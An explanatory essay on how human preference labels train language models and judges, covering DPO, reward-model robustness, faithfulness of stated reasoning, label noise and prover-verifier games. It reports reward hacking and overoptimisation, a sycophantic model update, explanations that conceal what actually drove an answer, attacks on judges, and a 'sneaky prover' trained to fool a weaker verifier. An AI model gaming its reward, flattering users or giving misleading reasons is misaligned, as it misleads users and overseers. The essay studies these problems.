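# Can human preference feedback make AI reasoning more legible and AI judgements more robust?

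## Preference labels, legible reasoning and robust judgement

Preference training is a family of methods that use people's choices between pairs of outputs to shape the behaviour of AI systems, mostly large language models. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers then use many such choices to train a model to write the sort of answer people pick, or to train a second model to do the picking. Nobody has to define a good answer, which helps because people can usually recognise one even when they could not write it themselves or express "good" as a formula.

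Researchers have hoped that the same choices could also produce legible reasoning and robust judgement. Legible reasoning consists of written steps that a given reader can follow and check. Robust judgement means that verdicts on answers stay correct when something irrelevant changes, such as an answer's length, or when someone tries to win a verdict they don't deserve. It is not obvious that a record of which answers people liked better should produce either of these, let alone both.

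### From a comparison to a score

*Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives two answers to an arithmetic problem. Soldiers have to build a 2,000-metre line, and they average 350 metres a day for the first three days. How much must they build on each of the two days left? Both answers start from (2000 − 350 × 3) ÷ 2. Answer 1 simplifies this to 1400 ÷ 2 and gets 700 metres. Answer 2 simplifies it to 950 ÷ 2 and gets 475 metres, which is correct. A person who picks Answer 2 produces a preference label, which is a record that one output is better than another.

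The form often lets the person say how strongly they prefer an answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes scales of five or eight points, running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers usually discard these degrees and keep only which answer was "chosen" and which was "rejected". The chosen answer was judged better than the other, but it may still be wrong. If Answer 2 had given 480 metres, a labeller might still have picked it as the less wrong of the two, and the label would look the same.

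To get from labels to a number that a computer can maximise, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that only the gap between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one answer:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 between two answers' scores gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. As Lambert points out, adding ten to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score of 4 on its own doesn't show whether an answer is good.

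Training then fits the scores by reducing the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over the labelled pairs. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer higher by 1, and 1.31 if it scores the rejected answer higher by 1. Training raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected ones, most strongly where the model has the order backwards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, stresses that modelling preferences this way does not imply that human values really are single numbers. The approach is useful because it gives a simple loss. The data underdetermine the scores for kinds of answer that the labels don't cover. For example, if the correct solution in the training pairs was nearly always the longer one, a score for correctness and a score for length fit almost equally well.

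### From scores to a policy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer. The fitted scorer, or reward model, scores it, and the training algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards answers that score well. A penalty, weighted by a constant β, discourages the policy from drifting too far from the reference model, which is the model it started as. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence, which grows as the two models' probabilities for the same text differ more.

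*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) dispensed with the separate reward model. The method, DPO for short, relies on a piece of algebra that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. For any reward r, the policy that best trades reward against drift has an exact form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π_ref the reference model, and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Z(x) cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two answers to the same prompt, because both rewards contain it. The result depends only on how much more likely each answer is under the policy than under the reference model, so developers can train the policy directly on the labels with the same logistic loss. If β is 0.1, an implied reward gap of 1 means that training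 has multiplied the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one by e^10, or about 22,000, spread over all the words in both.

### A number, or a number with reasons

A scalar reward model is usually a language model with its text output replaced by a small layer that outputs one number per answer. In the soldiers example, it might score Answer 1 at 0.2 and Answer 2 at 1.2. Those scores imply a 73% preference for Answer 2, which is correct, but the model shows no reasoning behind them.

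A generative judge is a language model that reads the question and both answers, writes its reasons (the rationale) and then names the better answer (the verdict). A developer can prompt an existing model to do this, with instructions to ignore the order and length of the answers, or train one on preference labels. For the soldiers question, a useful rationale would be one line stating that Answer 1 gets the subtraction wrong. Con-J, the judge that Ye and colleagues trained, gave the right verdict with a different rationale. It called Answer 1 "straightforward and accurate", described Answer 2 as also correct and a little simpler in expression, and never mentioned the subtraction.

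*CAMEL* (2026) describes scalar models as efficient and stable but hard to interpret, and notes that a judge that writes out its reasons uses more compute with every word. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) adds that generative judges vary more from one run to the next, while scalar models give opaque scores prone to surface bias.

### Legible, plausible, faithful

A written reason can be good in three ways, which people often confuse. Legibility is how easily a given reader can follow and check it. Plausibility is how convincing it looks, whether or not it is right. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasons produced the answer.

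Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, reproduce a case in which a model's explanations are easy to follow but may not reflect what drove its answers. The model must say whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible, where option A means implausible and option B means plausible. It picks B and explains that throw-ins are common in football and a skilled player like Silva could well take one. When the options are swapped so that B means implausible, the model picks B again, but explains that throw-ins fall to goalkeepers or defenders, not midfielders like Silva. Either explanation might satisfy a reader who saw only that one and knew little football. Neither mentions the order of the options, which is the only thing that changed. A single swap could be chance, since these models sample their words at random, but a model that keeps doing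 this over many swaps is giving reasons that did not drive its choice. Explanations may also hide influences that matter much more than option order. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, found explanations that concealed the effect of social bias on the answer.

Legibility has to be defined for a particular reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a weaker model as the reader, gives it progressively longer openings of a stronger model's reasoning, and tracks how its accuracy on the problem changes. Faithfulness to the model's decision process is harder to measure because nobody can observe that process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and that results can differ between tasks and models.

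The same difficulty applies to individual steps in a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A reader can understand every step without knowing which ones affected the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) let a model continue many times from each point in its reasoning and recorded how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error might lie in the coordinates of point A. Although the two remarks read alike, only the later one changed the probability of reaching the final answer, raising it from about 52% to about 94%. Capable language models that tried to identify the important steps from the text did better than a simple baseline, but well below the best performance possible given the measurement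 noise.

### Four ways for a judgement to break

If we pad Answer 1 in the soldiers example with a restatement of the question and a polite closing line, its arithmetic is still wrong, so a judge that switches to Answer 1 has failed on an irrelevant edit. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change under such edits. We also need to measure whether the verdicts are correct, because a judge that always picks the answer on the left will never flip when an answer is padded.

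A judge may also fail on new kinds of input. For example, one trained on poems and headlines may judge those consistently but do very badly on arithmetic. *Open Rubric System* (2026) points to such failures in scalar models. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) reports that a judge fine-tuned on people's choices matched Bradley–Terry models on familiar prompts and did significantly better on unfamiliar ones.

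People can also attack a judge deliberately. Someone who wants Answer 1 to win might add that a mathematician has checked the result, or search for a phrase that happens to raise the score. Ordinary test pairs contain few such answers, so a judge can do well on them and still be easy to fool.

Optimisation needs no malice at all. During training the policy drifts towards whatever scores well, including whatever scores well by mistake. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the learned reward goes on rising while real quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it by letting a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human labellers, training a proxy on its labels and then optimising a policy against the proxy. Under reinforcement learning the gold score followed a curve:

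R(d) = d (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are fitted constants. The score rises to a peak at d = e^(a/b − 1), then falls, and by the formula the entire gain is lost once d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given d. The gold scores came from a model rather than from people, which limits the finding but made the measurement affordable. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the earlier work varied the amount of preference data but did not arrive at an explicit law for it.

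Removing the reward model does not prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for real quality, and that correcting for length did not eliminate the problem. The problem also occurs in products. In *Lecture 9* of the course accompanying his textbook, Lambert describes the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and withdrew three days later because the model would validate nearly anything a user told it. OpenAI's metrics had looked good during training.

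### One remedy or two?

Critics of scalar reward models complain that the models give no reasons and that they learn shortcuts, such as favouring long answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) links the two problems, arguing that the models' dense, black-box features make it easy for a policy to exploit spurious correlations. If this is right, making a judge give reasons might fix both problems, which is what Ye and colleagues set out to show with Con-J.

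Human preference feedback might improve both legibility and robustness because the two gains share a cause. A judge that has to write "2000 − 1050 is 950" before its verdict has to do the subtraction, and a polite closing line should then influence the verdict much less. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports a related and suggestive result. Training for faithfulness alone raised legibility scores by 1.5 points on average, while training for correct answers alone lowered them by 2.1. But those figures link legibility to faithfulness, not to robustness, and a language model did the grading.

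The gains in legibility and robustness might also be independent. Language models write readable prose whether or not it affects their decisions. A generative judge could be robust because of what it retained from pretraining, while its rationale has no effect on the verdict. Developers would still get both benefits, but improving the rationales would not improve the judgements.

Legible reasoning and robust judgement can also conflict. If people reward the rationales they find convincing, the AI judge may learn to write persuasively rather than judge correctly. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the push for more plausible explanations may make them less faithful. A wrong verdict is also harder to catch when it comes with a polished defence than when it is just a number.

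The standard measure, preference accuracy, cannot show which of these holds. It is the share of held-out pairs (pairs kept out of training) on which a model picks the output that people preferred, and very different judges can get the same score. Suppose that the preferred answer is the longer one in 70% of the pairs. A judge that always picks the longer answer scores 70%, and so does a judge that checks the content but makes mistakes on 30% of the pairs, regardless of length. If every worse answer is then padded until it is the longer of the two, the first judge's score drops to zero, while the second's stays about the same.

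Real judges differ in much this way. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, on a request for advertisements with a limit of 100 characters. Both picked the answer that the human expert preferred. The expert had listed four points, including that the losing answer broke the limit and left out the product's name. o3 gave three of these points and o3-mini gave none. o3-mini credited the winning answer for its claim that its slogans were under 100 characters, but did not count them. An attacker could exploit a judge that accepts such claims unchecked. Matching an expert's list does not prove that o3's reasons drove its verdict, but the case does show how little a verdict alone reveals about a judge's reasoning.

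Part of the problem is that a verdict has only two possible values, so a random guess is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that judges comparing two answers often pick the right one but support it with a flawed critique, whereas models rarely reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through invalid reasoning, because there are so many possible wrong answers.

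Higher accuracy also doesn't guarantee a better training signal. *RRC* (2026) trained a scalar model and a generative judge from the same base model on the same labels. The judge was far better at ranking answers, but using its verdict probabilities as the reward in reinforcement learning brought only marginal gains. Separating the three possibilities requires changing the rationales and measuring the effect on the verdicts. If gains in legibility and robustness share a cause, corrupting the reasons should make verdicts flip more often. If they are independent, it should make no difference, and if they conflict, rewarding more persuasive reasons should make the judge easier to fool.

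## What a comparison tells the learner and what it leaves out

When a person picks Answer 2 in the soldiers problem, the learner receives only the information that Answer 2 ranks above Answer 1. The label is the same whether the person checked the subtraction or just liked the layout. It also doesn't record how much worse the losing answer is, so an answer that is 225 metres too high counts as one loss, just as an answer with a stray comma would.

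A comparison doesn't give the reason for a preference, so a learner may credit the wrong feature of an answer. It also doesn't show how much better the preferred answer is, so the learner can't tell which improvements are worth giving up for others, and training constantly forces such trade-offs. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The overall loss fell, but for 27% of the prompts it ended up higher than it had started. The labels couldn't show whether the improvement on other prompts outweighed the decline on these.

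### Training as an election

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, work out how much a learner can lose this way. They treat a pretrained model as a set of m strategies, such as answering directly or checking every step, and assume that post-training only changes which strategy the model uses for each query. This is a simplification, but it has some support. Models already show reasoning behaviours before post-training, and reinforcement learning on a single example can work well.

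In this analogy, the queries are voters and the strategies are candidates. Each query has a ranking of the strategies by how useful their responses are, and a labeller who compares two responses reveals part of that ranking. The model can't distinguish every query, so it must use one strategy for each group of queries it can't tell apart.

Standard RLHF then elects the same winner as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot. Zhao and colleagues take this equivalence from earlier work by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell. We can see why it holds from the Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose that each strategy has a single score r for all the queries, and that labellers compare every pair of strategies equally often. The loss is lowest when, for every strategy i,

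Σ_j σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ_j (share of queries on which i beats j)

where both sums run over the other strategies. The right-hand side is i's Borda score divided by the number of queries. The left-hand side is larger for strategies with higher scores, so the strategy with the most Borda points also gets the highest reward.

Here is an election with three queries, using one of the cases that Zhao and colleagues' example allows:

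| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

C is always close to the best strategy for a query, though never the best. A gets two points on each of the first two queries and none on the third, for a total of four. C comes second every time and gets three points. A therefore wins, even though C would be much more useful overall. If we fit Bradley–Terry scores to these rankings, A gets about 0.47, C gets 0 and B gets about −0.47. More labels would make these scores more precise but wouldn't put C ahead of A.

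Borda measures consensus only by rank, so a second-place response earns one point whether it was nearly perfect or nearly useless. This is why C can lose even though *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes Borda as favouring consensus candidates.

Suppose C had a utility of 0.1 on every query instead of 0.9. Its total would be 0.3 and A would be the right choice, but C would still come second each time, so every label would be the same and no algorithm could distinguish the two cases from the labels. Whitfill and Slocum prove their general result in the same way, by showing that two sets of preferences can agree on every prompt but weigh the prompts differently, and so call for different models. In their example, a model fixes a dangerous medical error, worth 100 units, but loses two comparisons out of three because it does slightly worse on two other prompts, worth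 0.2 units each.

### How large the loss can be

Social choice theorists call this loss "distortion" and define it as the best average utility the model could have reached divided by the average utility it did reach. In the three-query election, the distortion is 2.7 ÷ 2, or 1.35.

The distortion can be much larger. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model, and any algorithm that learns only from preferences, there is some objective on which the distortion is at least of order √m, where m is the number of strategies available to the model. This holds even with unlimited, noiseless labels collected during training, provided there are far more possible queries than the model has strategies or internal ways of representing queries. With 100 strategies, √m is 10, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it. In the proof, they construct the objective after the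 algorithm has finished training the model. For each group of queries that the trained model can't tell apart, they pick a strategy that the model rarely uses. They then set the utilities, without changing any ranking, so that some of those queries gain a great deal from that strategy while for the rest the choice of strategy hardly matters.

One objection is that real labels are noisy and the noise carries information. The Bradley–Terry model relies on this to treat a 95% preference as a bigger gap than a 55% one. Earlier theoretical work found that RLHF can reach the best policy if people's choices follow the model's exponential form.

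Zhao and colleagues reply that the developer would have to know the form, and that other plausible forms don't help. Take a version in which the chance of choosing A over B is u_A / (u_A + u_B), where u is utility. Utilities of 1 and 0.5 give the better response a 67% chance of winning, but so do utilities of 0.01 and 0.005. The labels reveal ratios within a query and not how much the query matters. Under this noise model the bound rises to order m. (The two bounds don't show that noise makes things worse. The √m bound holds even if each query's utilities have to sum to one, and the larger bound drops that restriction.)

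Whitfill and Slocum reply, more practically, that almost everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with it, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. Both pairs give choice frequencies near 100%, so Bradley–Terry treats them as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one comparison per pair, which isn't enough to measure how often people choose one option over the other.

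These worst-case theorems show that a bad objective exists for every model and algorithm. They don't show that helpfulness or correctness is such an objective, or how often developers run into one. If the most useful strategy also wins most of its comparisons, the learner loses little, which would fit RLHF's good record in teaching models to follow instructions.

So far everyone has agreed about which response is better, but disagreement adds a separate loss. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two of five people rank red above green above blue, and the other three rank blue above red above green. Borda gives red 7 points and blue 6, so red wins although a majority prefers blue. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) bounds this loss when users are the voters. For Borda, and so for RLHF in this setting, the distortion lies between roughly β and the order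 of β², where β now stands for how sharply people's choices follow their utilities. A different voting rule, maximal lotteries, reduces it to about β/2. Neither figure grows with the number of candidates, so the result is milder than that of Zhao and colleagues. It also has critics. The bibliography of *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists a reply with a title describing RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

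### Why checking one's work can lose the vote

Zhao and colleagues think that careful reasoning is often in C's position. Backtracking, where a model stops to doubt or redo an earlier step, takes up the reader's time on every problem but corrects the answer on only a few. Suppose a direct solution is right 90% of the time and has utility 1 when right and 0 when wrong. A backtracking solution is always right but long-winded, so its utility is 0.95. Backtracking has the higher average utility (0.95 against 0.9) but loses nine comparisons out of ten.

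To test whether models backtrack selectively, Gemini 2.0 Pro was used to classify the backtracking in answers to ten problems by DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length. The vast majority of it served no purpose. The proposed explanation is that R1 learned a general habit of caution and can't tell in advance when backtracking will help. The sample is tiny, but the explanation is plausible.

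They also tested how a labeller would treat backtracking. They took 50 questions from each of the MATH and LiveBench test sets and had Gemini 2.0 Flash answer each question ten times. They discarded the wrong answers and paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct one that did not. Gemini 2.0 Pro then acted as the labeller, with either standard labelling instructions modelled on those of an early RLHF project or a short request to pick the better response. The table gives the share of pairs in which it chose the answer without backtracking.

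| Answers in each pair | Instructions | LiveBench | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest direct, longest backtracking | Standard | 52% | 78% |
| Shortest direct, longest backtracking | Short | 70% | 94% |
| Shortest direct, shortest backtracking | Standard | 56% | 72% |
| Shortest direct, shortest backtracking | Short | 70% | 78% |

The preference on MATH is clear, and it remains when both answers are the shortest of their kind, so length probably doesn't explain all of it. The LiveBench results under standard instructions are weak. With at most 50 pairs, 52% against 41% for backtracking could easily be due to chance.

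More importantly, a language model did all the labelling, so the experiment is evidence about that one model's preferences. Human annotators may be more or less patient with a solution that has "wait" every few lines. Keeping only correct answers also removes every case in which backtracking would have improved the answer. That is fair for a test of style, but a real dataset would include some of those cases.

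The simulated annotator was not obviously wrong either. If two solutions are both correct, the one without detours is usually easier to follow, so a person who cares about legibility has good reason to choose it. But if the learner generalises from many such choices to a policy of not checking, training for legible reasoning could make the reasoning less reliable, even if no pair is mislabelled.

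### Asking for the size

The most promising repair the same theory suggests is to collect a few numerical ratings alongside the comparisons. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps distortion below a constant with a number of ratings proportional to log² m, where m is the number of strategies. Going from 100 strategies to 10,000 would then only quadruple the number of ratings. In the three-query election, learning that C's responses score 0.9 and not 0.1 would be enough.

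Labellers could also declare a tie unless one response is much better. If we treat a difference of 0.1 as a tie and give half a point to each side, C gets 4.5 points, A gets 3 and B gets 1.5, so the right strategy wins. This works only where rough categories such as "good enough" and "bad" capture what matters, because it discards finer differences in quality.

A developer can also change the instructions, for example by asking labellers not to penalise unnecessary backtracking. Instructions do have some effect. In the first comparison on LiveBench, moving from the short version to the standard one cut the preference for direct answers from 70% to 52%. But the developer has to know beforehand which habits are worth protecting, and learning from outcomes is partly meant to discover habits that nobody thought to ask for.

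Whitfill and Slocum measured how strongly labellers preferred one response to another by asking how much they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. They gathered more than 25,000 such judgements, which the labellers reported took 6–10% longer per item than a plain choice. A modified version of DPO then fits the gap in implied reward between the two responses to the stated amount, whereas ordinary DPO uses only which response the labeller preferred.

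In the most direct test, two candidate models differed on just three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on how strongly people preferred one response to another favoured the labellers' chosen model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for training on order alone. The difference comes from the 48 of 401 cases in which the two methods disagreed.

In a fuller training run, preference accuracy barely distinguished ordinary DPO from a method trained on the amounts people said they would pay. On held-out pairs, the method trained on amounts picked the preferred response 51.6% of the time and ordinary DPO 51.1%, both barely above chance. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each pair by how much people would pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%, a real difference in what the models got right that the unweighted measure would have hidden. Ordinary DPO did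 better on pairs that differed only in style. The amounts were also hypothetical, and people may be careless with imaginary money.

### Do people know what they preferred?

All of this assumes that the person had a preference and that the label recorded it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold such preferences by borrowing the choice-blindness experiment from psychology. In the original, experimenters asked people to choose between two photographs of faces. They then secretly handed people the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it, and most didn't notice the swap.

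Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After four of the choices, the next page labelled the rejected response as the participant's choice and asked them to justify it. Participants did not object in 91% of the 200 swapped trials. One participant, comparing two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, had chosen the one that mentions Venus. When shown the other, which calls Lucifer a planet, this person praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

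This result doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the swap came after the click and the recorded label was the one the person had meant to give. The page also showed only one response, with nothing to compare it to. And most participants didn't invent reasons for the wrong answer. Language models that sorted the justifications traced 21% to the swapped response and 34.5% to the response the person had originally chosen, while another 35.5% were too vague to trace. That vagueness is a problem for anyone who hopes to recover the missing reasons by asking for them afterwards, since "Good response. I like it" would fit any label.

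The low agreement rate in the same study may matter more. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on 56.1% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Wu puts agreement between the dataset's own researchers and its annotators at about 63%. Many of these pairs are probably so close that people have no strong preference.

Replacing people with language models doesn't obviously help. Wu told fifteen models that they had picked the response they had rejected. Nine detected nearly every false attribution, but some relied on their own earlier explanation. When the models had first given only a choice, without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false claim rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Under explicit pressure to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time.

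Wu tested how bad labels affect a reward model by randomly reversing some of the labels on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered a small reward model's preference accuracy by only 0.9 points. Reversing 20% lowered it by 2.5 points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. Yet the model trained with 10% of its labels reversed picked a different answer from the model trained on the original labels on 11% of the test pairs. As more labels were reversed, the average gap between the small model's scores for preferred and rejected answers also shrank, halving when about 16% were reversed. For a larger model, the gap halved at about 33%.

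Accuracy holds up because, given enough data, the preferred option still wins most comparisons when fewer than half the labels are randomly reversed. If people prefer A with probability p, and a random fraction s of the labels is reversed, A wins with probability s + (1 − 2s)p. When p is 88%, a score gap of 2, reversing 10% of the labels lowers A's probability of winning to 80%, a gap of about 1.4.

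It is less clear whether the shrunken gaps do harm. Wu had each corrupted model pick the best of up to 64 candidate responses and scored the picks with the clean model. The gain from choosing disappeared at 50% corruption, but it had to, because labels at that level contain no information. The clean model is also an imperfect stand-in for people. Still, the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more candidates to choose from, so someone auditing only those scores would have found nothing wrong.

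### Changing the question

If preferences depend on how people are asked, better questions might help. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a simple driving game. A vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. People compared two short stretches of driving, which they could judge by the points collected or by how close the driver's decisions came to the best possible ones. A stretch that collects a coin while heading away from the goal can earn more points than the other stretch despite worse decisions.

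Showing people the relevant number next to each stretch of play moved their choices firmly towards the chosen standard, with about 40 people in each group. This is only a proof of concept, since a developer who already had the number wouldn't need the preferences. Training people to apply a standard also worked, with ten people per group. When they moved to a new game, the training carried over for judging by points but not for judging by decision quality, which is harder to compute and may have worn them out.

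Rewording the question did less. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted choices slightly towards points, and a question about better decision-making had no statistically significant effect. In a version of the game with random teleporting, a question meant to promote one standard significantly promoted another. People trained to judge by points did so more consistently, but their labels produced worse reward functions than the untrained group's.

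These experiments used small groups and driving games with known rewards, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the standards mostly coincide when people judge single responses from a language model. The standards could differ again when a response includes a long chain of thought. A lucky guess may beat a sound derivation with a slip at the end if people judge the outcome, and lose if they judge the decisions. Labellers asked "Which response is better?" have to choose a standard themselves, and their labels don't record which one they used.

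The timing of the judgement also matters. Evaluators in ordinary RLHF judge a response on first impression, but *RLHS* (2025) has them judge it after seeing a simulation of its consequences. *RLHS* reports better alignment with what users wanted, in comparisons where AI feedback replaced human feedback.

Instructions can also be too strict. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) warn against defining a vague concept so tightly that the labels no longer reflect what ordinary people mean by it. They retell the story of a research team that worked hard to get its annotators to agree on how violent television programmes were. The annotators did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll still recommend practice rounds, short tasks and small pilot studies to remove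 careless errors.

### What more labels can repair

Random mistakes are the easiest to deal with because the developer can make up for them by collecting more labels, though this is expensive. If mistakes reverse a fraction s of the labels, the evidence in each label shrinks to 1 − 2s of its original strength, and by a standard rule of thumb the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2s)² times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many at 10% and about six times as many at 30%. Repeated labels on the same pair can also show how divided people are, which a single label can't.

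More labels don't help when labellers' mistakes are biased in one direction. If a confident wrong answer fools 60% of labellers, a larger dataset only makes the learner more certain of it. Wu's most worrying result concerns mistakes of this kind. Reversing the 30% of pairs on which the reward model was least certain nearly destroyed its signal, while reversing the 30% on which it was most certain left the signal largely intact. People are most likely to err on close calls, though in practice their choices would probably be closer to random than consistently reversed.

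Some labels may not reflect any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check for this before aggregating labels. They suggest asking people the same question again later, or in different words. If someone's ratings of a routine greeting vary widely, the developer should discard or downweight them. If someone's answers depend on what the question brings to mind, the developer should improve the question and treat the answers with caution. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the verdicts depend on which annotators are included, but not that the new verdicts are better.

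Consistency checks also miss the common problem of annotators interpreting a question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, yet each may answer consistently. More labels from them would not settle which meaning the developer intended, but rewriting the question or asking them how they understood it might. If they understood it the same way and still disagreed, Ghafouri and colleagues would keep the disagreement, because it reflects a real difference in values.

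More comparisons can't show how strongly people prefer one option to another unless the noise in their choices has a known and convenient form. A modest number of ratings, or of amounts of imaginary money assigned to the options, would reveal much more about this than another million ordinary comparisons.

Comparisons can sometimes recover a missing reason, but only if they are carefully chosen. If a developer adds pairs in which the longer answer is wrong as often as it is right, length stops predicting the label and the learner is less likely to rely on it. But the developer must first suspect that length is a problem. For the soldiers problem, the developer would have to pair a neat answer containing a wrong subtraction with a messy one containing a correct subtraction, or get the labeller to write down that 2000 − 1050 is 950 while they still remember the choice.

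## Training solutions that a weaker checker can follow

A developer can reward a model for writing solutions that a weaker reader can check, instead of asking people which of two solutions they prefer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using grade-school word problems much like the one about the soldiers. A small language model checked solutions during training, and people with very little time did so afterwards.

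They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only on whether its final answer was right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and solved each problem in several ways. Late in training they became largely unintelligible, while still ending in the right number. As training went on, contractors with 45 seconds per solution got slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Their performance declined most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

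The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into a similar problem. It trained its model R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and for separating its reasoning from its answer. The model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

### A rule about language

For the successor model, R1, DeepSeek dealt with the mixing by adding a reward that a program can compute by counting:

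R_language = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

If 20 of the 200 words in the reasoning about an English question are Chinese, the reward is 0.9. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this reward causes a "slight degradation" in the model's performance, but defends it by saying that it makes the reasoning more readable and so fits human preferences.

The rule did not require anyone to express such a preference, and it captures very little of what makes reasoning readable, since fluent English nonsense would earn the full reward. DeepSeek did use preference pairs elsewhere in R1's training, but another language model, DeepSeek-V3, labelled the 66,000 pairs for helpfulness. The resulting reward model scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. DeepSeek also limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the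 final stage, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues wanted a training target closer to the act of checking. They call a prover, the model that writes solutions, checkable if it meets two conditions, completeness and soundness. Completeness means the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those written to fool it by a model as capable as the prover. A verifier could accept every correct solution by accepting everything, so the training needs an adversary.

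The verifier in the main run was a small language model with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. It reads a problem and a solution and gives a score. Kirchner and colleagues trained it on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions with the Bradley–Terry loss, plus a term that keeps the scores centred on zero. That makes it a scalar reward model like any other, except that its labels come from a program that compares the final answer with an answer key. (A solution that reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out therefore counts as correct.)

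The helpful prover and the sneaky prover are one large model with two different prompts. The sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer. The model writes a batch of solutions to a problem in one of the roles, the verifier scores them, and the training algorithm subtracts the batch average from each score to get V′. The reward is then:

- V′, if V′ is above zero and the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky)
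- −V′, if V′ is above zero and the solution doesn't suit the role
- −1, if V′ is zero or below

Suppose four solutions from the helpful prover score 2, 1, 0 and −1. Subtracting the average, 0.5, gives V′ values of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. If the first solution is right and the second wrong, they earn 1.5 and −0.5. The other two earn −1 whether they are right or not. A correct solution that the verifier scores below average therefore loses more than a wrong one that it scores slightly above average. Kirchner and colleagues designed the reward this way to put convincing the verifier ahead of being correct.

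Half the training problems go to the verifier and half to the prover. Each round trains a new verifier, then trains the prover against it until the verifier scores the sneaky solutions as high as the correct helpful ones. Those solutions then go into the next verifier's training data. Both models start each round from their original weights, so only the verifier's growing set of training solutions carries over.

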